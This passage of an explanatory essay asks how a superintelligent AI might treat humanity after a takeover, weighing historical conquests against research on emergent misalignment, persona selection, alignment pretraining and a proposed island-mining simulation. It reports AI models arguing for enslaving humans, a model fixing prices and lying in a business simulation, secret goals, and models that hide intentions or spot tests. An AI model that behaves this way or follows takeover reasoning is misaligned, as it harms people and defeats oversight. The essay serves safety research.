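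Nearly everything here depends on the 85 per cent estimate. One reader of his notes for Redwood Research put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If that reader is right, industrial growth alone would probably kill nearly everyone in most takeovers. We cannot yet tell from any experiment or historical case which estimate is closer.

John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI risk, thinks Greenblatt overestimates the chance that a large part of humanity dies and the rest survives. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either defeat the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares human defences to hospitals in a pandemic, which keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed and deaths rise sharply. He also cites airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal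 ones kill everyone on board.

Levin gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance that it causes extinction or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. That figure is consistent with the others if no takeover happens in the outcomes with few deaths and about half of people die in the middle group, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89. Levin therefore seems to assume that AIs with full control would almost never leave most people alive, which Christiano disputes.

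History also contains many of the intermediate outcomes that Levin thinks are unlikely. Most of the Herero died, but thousands survived, and the Māori population fell by about half. Destruction usually stopped short of extinction because the killers had limited reach, grew tired or wanted workers. A superintelligence might have none of these reasons to stop, so Levin could still be right about AI. But a plane crash is over in seconds and everyone on board is in the same place, so it is a poor model for what happens to a population spread across a planet.

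### Conquistadors and colonies as analogies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that an AI might not need an enormous advantage to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Incas with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese troops, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. All three had somewhat better technology than their opponents, and Kokotajlo thinks they were also better at strategy and diplomacy. They won even though they knew little about the places they invaded and faced infighting on their own side.

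Kokotajlo isn't a historian, and he writes that his cases don't prove anything about AI. After readers pointed to the importance of disease, he added that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but he withdrew this after reading three long histories. He also claims that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, which is doubtful. For example, Spanish expeditions that landed in Florida in 1528 and 1539 ended in disaster.

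We can learn more from Kokotajlo's cases about how a small force might win than about how it would treat the losers. The exception is the fate of the conquerors' allies. Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 native warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region, although Tlaxcala, the most important ally, kept its own government and some privileges for generations. Kokotajlo imagines AIs that advise one human faction, help it defeat the others and end up ruling it.

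In 2026 the economist James Miller published a much larger collection of precedents in an essay he wrote with extensive help from AI. He lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with cases from history, business or biology. He compares humanity to Aboriginal Australians, who lost their land to settlers who treated their values and institutions as negligible. He also cites the European partition of Africa, the Norman conquest of England and the East India Company, which began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India.

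Miller picked cases that had turned out badly because he wanted to show that fears about superintelligence have precedents. The cases do show this, but to estimate how likely such outcomes are, he would also have needed cases that hadn't turned out badly.

Miller's examples of conquest ended very differently for the conquered. Settlers and disease destroyed many Aboriginal peoples in Australia, whereas the Normans and the East India Company ruled populations whose work and taxes they needed. If a superintelligence would have no use for human labour, Australia is the closer parallel. Miller's examples of hired soldiers who turned on their employers may fit the beginning of a takeover better, because an AI would probably already be working inside human institutions. The Mamluks, slave soldiers who overthrew Egypt's rulers in the thirteenth century, already controlled the main army, the forts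 and the treasury. But like the Normans and the Company, they then lived off the people they ruled.

### Differences from every human conquest

All human conquerors needed air, water and food, so they had a reason to keep the land they took fit for human life. Machines could work in climates that would kill us. Conquerors also had children with the people they defeated, as Spaniards did with the Taíno. An AI can't absorb people in this way. The closest equivalent might be copying human minds into computers, which many people would not regard as survival.

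Conquerors also depended on soldiers, officials and local allies, who sometimes refused to kill. A strong enough AI could do without such people, which would be dangerous if it wanted us dead but could help us if it wanted us alive. When Charles V tried to protect the native people of Peru, Spanish settlers disobeyed him. An AI that decided to spare humanity would not have this problem if it controlled its own copies.

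The biggest difference in our favour is that people design and train AIs, whereas the Taíno had no say in how Spaniards were raised. Developers can choose what behaviour to reward, test an AI before it has much power, and decide not to release it. They also train it on an enormous amount of human writing, which includes both Las Casas's defence of the Taíno and Trotha's order to shoot the Herero.

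Yudkowsky and Soares consider good behaviour in training weak evidence of how an AI would act once it was powerful. They argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice. It may have other reasons for acting that way, and power would give it many more options. Tests on today's AI systems can't establish how a superintelligence would treat us, but they can show which of these human examples the systems follow when they have power over someone weaker.

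## Do AI systems trained on human text reproduce these patterns?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn from human writing. A model could learn a script from accounts of conquest, a familiar course of action toward a weaker party. Researchers have studied how text shapes a model's behavior in general, but have done much less work on how models treat people they have power over.

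### How text could become conduct

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a document, a stage called pretraining. To predict the next line of a novel or a general's letter, the model has to learn how people like the character or the general tend to think and act. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pretrained model to an author who can write many characters. Developers then train the model on conversations in which an AI assistant gives good answers. The paper, by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that this later training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

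In their account, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the kind of person who would give it. The model can also learn from descriptions alone. In a 2023 experiment that they cite, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had never been shown an example of Pangolin's answers.

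Models can also reproduce scripts from fiction. Researchers wrote the start of a private thought in which Claude Opus 4 was hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded this goal. But the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the result shows only that the model could reproduce the script.

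Writing about conquest contains many views and kinds of behavior that a model could imitate. A model trained on accounts of the Herero may be able to imitate Trotha's order to shoot them, Leutwein's objections, a missionary's protest and a modern historian's condemnation. An experiment with invented stories suggests that we can't predict which of these the Assistant will follow by counting how often each appears.

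In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about helpful people and 4,000 about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the two habits, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary conversations afterwards, the Assistant copied the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10 per cent. Both kinds of story were equally common, so the difference came from how closely the characters resembled the Assistant. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive characters' habit, so it had learned both.

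Even rare examples can affect a model's behaviour. The same team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. With no such stories in the training set, the rate after an insult was 0.9 per cent.

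These results could be good news, because an AI assistant probably resembles Las Casas more than Trotha. But it may also resemble Richard Pratt, who thought his boarding school was rescuing its pupils. In another *Story Imprinting* experiment, GPT-4.1 picked up habits from characters linked to elite universities 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for otherwise identical characters linked to less prestigious universities. If the same effect holds for history, a model might copy well-meaning administrators more readily than the people they governed. This is a guess, since none of the stories involved conquest. The researchers also used thousands of very similar stories just before testing, whereas accounts of conquest are scattered through a model's pretraining.

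### Carlsmith on human and alien motives

Human patterns of behaviour matter less if an AI's motives turn out to be nothing like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to produce a complicated mix of strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour in training. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was speaking only for himself, discussed this claim in a December 2025 talk.

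Carlsmith gave several reasons to expect something more human. Evolution could not give early animals the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes, but a language model already has human concepts such as goodness from pretraining. Researchers often find features inside models that people can interpret. It has also been fairly easy to turn models into decent assistants, and he thinks that people who count each strange failure as evidence of alien motives should count these successes too.

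He still finds it plausible that an AI's motives will be alien, because models are built very differently from people and sometimes behave oddly. For example, an OpenAI model reasoning about whether to cheat on a task kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions".

Carlsmith doesn't think either answer settles whether AI will be safe. A program that labels photographs can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still work well on most new pictures. An AI with odd motives might also behave acceptably in the situations that matter. But he wouldn't trust a human with unlimited power over the universe. People don't usually let others shut them down or rewrite their values, and an AI with a human-like character might object to the way developers treat it. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions safely and help people with the next stage of the work.

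One listener objected that a company in a race might replace its whole AI design within weeks and put the new system in charge of its research. Carlsmith agreed that safety methods developed for the old design might then fail. How history applies to an AI would depend on whether its motives are human-like or alien. An AI with human-like motives might learn contempt for weaker peoples from human writing, while one with alien motives might feel no contempt and still take their land, for the reasons Soares gives.

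### Models that recommended enslaving humans

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with hidden security flaws. It then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task makes a model's behaviour worse in unrelated areas.

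The effect was real, but the most quoted figure overstates how common it was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that harmful answers made up 20 per cent of responses to eight questions that Betley's team had selected for interesting results, but 6 per cent of responses to 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 publicly available models, training each one twice. Only two became misaligned both times, and three more did once.

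Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts that didn't invite a harmful answer, such as an unfinished sentence about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. A model trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would track the person down with a gun. In five of the seven runs where the problem appeared, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping training earlier, when the model had already learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task.

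The apparent intent behind a training example makes a large difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that most of the effect in Betley's experiment disappeared when the user asked for the same flawed code for teaching purposes. Marks and his co-authors compare this to children, who learn to bully if adults praise them for bullying but learn to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play. A history of the Herero war that quotes Trotha's order may therefore teach a model something very different from propaganda that celebrates the order.

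In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tried to find where the harmful character comes from. They trained four models on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice, after which between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. All four models showed the effect, perhaps because bad medical or security advice is more obviously harmful than bad code.

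The researchers then looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a recognizable idea, and found some that had become stronger. When they artificially strengthened one of these in a model without the harmful training, up to 62 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Strengthening another produced the line "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Most of the features that caused misalignment involved pursuing power and control. Weakening one that the researchers labelled "AI Colonization Briefing" made a misaligned model behave much better.

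Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages to see what sort of writing these features respond to. The strongest matches were often about villains, domination and coercive control. Training models on those pages did not reliably make them misaligned, and many of their answers became incoherent instead. Training on questions and answers that another AI wrote from the pages raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for the same model trained on questions and answers from random pages. The question-and-answer format or the AI's phrasing therefore also mattered in this experiment, but the researchers couldn't tell which. The models' own training text is secret, so the researchers had to search a public collection and can't show that these pages created the features.

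Other researchers have found more reasons for caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and 13 sets of training examples. Deception increased most consistently, and models with similar overall scores could behave very differently. A misalignment score therefore doesn't measure how often a model would favour dominating people.

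The character in these experiments resembles a film villain. Few of the people who destroyed weaker populations talked like that. George Arthur regretted what was happening to the Aboriginal Tasmanians while his government kept giving their land to settlers. A test that looks for an open wish to enslave humanity could easily miss an AI that behaved like Arthur.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

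Emergent misalignment comes from training after pretraining, but in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining itself. They trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most writing about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

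The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. The harmful action would usually help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or protect its goals. They had written the invented documents to match only some of the questions.

| What the model read | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
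| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so 45 or 51 per cent is little evidence of a strong tendency to seek power. The fall to 6 per cent is much more impressive, especially because none of the invented documents matched the questions used to measure it.

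Much of this difference survived later training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on text about good AIs chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the version trained on extra stories of bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. They had the resources for only one training run per version. Training on text about good AIs also did not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

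Studies of larger or more realistic systems have had mixed results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on similar documents had lasting benefits, and other work in which the benefits were weaker when a model had to resist pressure. Anthropic reports that training on stories about admirable AIs, and on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, improved Claude's behaviour even on tests that looked nothing like those texts.

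All these researchers changed what models read about AI, not what they read about human conquest. The *Story Imprinting* experiments suggest that human characters can influence an AI too, but they don't show how much a history of Queensland matters. The results give developers a reason to add good examples before deleting terrible ones. Many of the helpful documents in Tice's experiment described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, and the debate over Mytilene is a similar story about humans.

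### Giving a model power over someone else

Economists study generosity with the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other must accept the offer. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), language models divided sums of $5 to $15 after researchers put them in a neutral or a "sad" condition. Models that reason before they answer gave more in the sad condition, as people tend to when they are sad. Models that answer immediately were less consistent. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a pot of $100 and compares prompts that call the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker.

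The game captures one feature of conquest, since the weaker player can't refuse or retaliate, but it leaves out most of the others. The recipient has no land to take, does no work for the model and can never become a threat. The model also loses a dollar for every dollar it gives, so the game can't test whether it would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. And a language model can't spend the money, so its choice may reflect only its prediction of how a person or a polite assistant would answer.

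Animals are a better comparison in some ways, because they can't bargain and people want their meat and land. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model compassion for animals. One uses ordinary documents, and the other uses questions that invite a callous reply, each paired with a compassionate answer. The researchers hypothesize that compassion learned from documents will carry over better to new situations. Even if it does, the model gives up nothing by answering kindly, so a harder test would have it run a farm where kindness to the animals reduced its profits.

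A model's answers to hypothetical questions can be a poor guide to how it acts. When Anthropic trained Claude on examples close to its tests for harmful actions, Claude did better on those tests but not on separate ones. Longer tasks can reveal more. Marks and his co-authors describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. It harmed other people while pursuing a goal, without being asked a moral question, which is closer to how most settlers behaved.

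### An experiment with the historical conditions

None of these experiments gives a model overwhelming power over people and then varies the threat they pose, the value of their land and labour, and how much the model would give up by sparing them. A simulation could do this. For example, a model could run a mining company on an island and score points for the ore it produces. It would control all the machines and weapons, and the several thousand islanders would have no way to defeat it. It would get no instructions about how to treat them.

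| Condition | Versions to compare | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The islanders are harmless, can damage a mine now, or might be able to in 20 years | Whether the model attacks people for what they might do later |
| Land | They live on top of the ore or somewhere else | Whether it removes people who are in the way |
| Labour | Robots can do all the work, or some of it needs islanders | Whether being useful protects them, and on what terms |
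| Cost of sparing them | Nothing, a millionth, 1 per cent, 10 per cent or half of the model's score | How much it will give up |

These versions can be combined in 60 ways, so running each combination 50 times would take 3,000 runs per model. Researchers would have to set the cost of sparing the islanders separately from where the islanders live, for example by charging the model for clean water.

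The main results would be how many islanders were alive at the end, how many still had their homes, and whether they governed themselves. Researchers should count deaths from pollution or hunger separately from killings that the model ordered, because many historical peoples died without anyone planning it. They could also describe the same situation to a fresh copy of the model and ask what it would do. Comparing its answer with the results of the long simulation would show how well the model's stated choices predict its actions.

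A model that drove the islanders off their land might be copying history, or it might simply be trying to score points. To tell which, researchers could look at runs where sparing the islanders wouldn't lower the model's score. They could also tell the same story once in colonial language, with words like "natives" and "settlement", and once in neutral language. The strongest test would train some copies of a model on stories in which powerful officials spare a weaker people, and other identical copies on an equal number of stories in which similar officials destroy one. If the two groups of copies then treated the islanders differently, the stories would be the likely cause.

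The model might also recognize that it is being tested. Researchers could hide the islanders' fate in a long, dull planning task, change the setting from an island to a distant moon, and avoid details from famous cases. They could also check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, and compare those runs with the rest. Another version could replace the islanders with rocks that take just as many resources to protect. A model that protected the rocks equally well would probably be following a general rule against damage rather than showing concern for people.

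Cruelty in such a simulation could mislead researchers, since people wipe out rivals in strategy games without wishing anyone harm. Good behaviour would also be hard to interpret. Carlsmith thinks researchers can learn a great deal by training models in different ways and watching how they behave in safe situations, but he warns that this fails if a model is deliberately hiding what it would do with real power.
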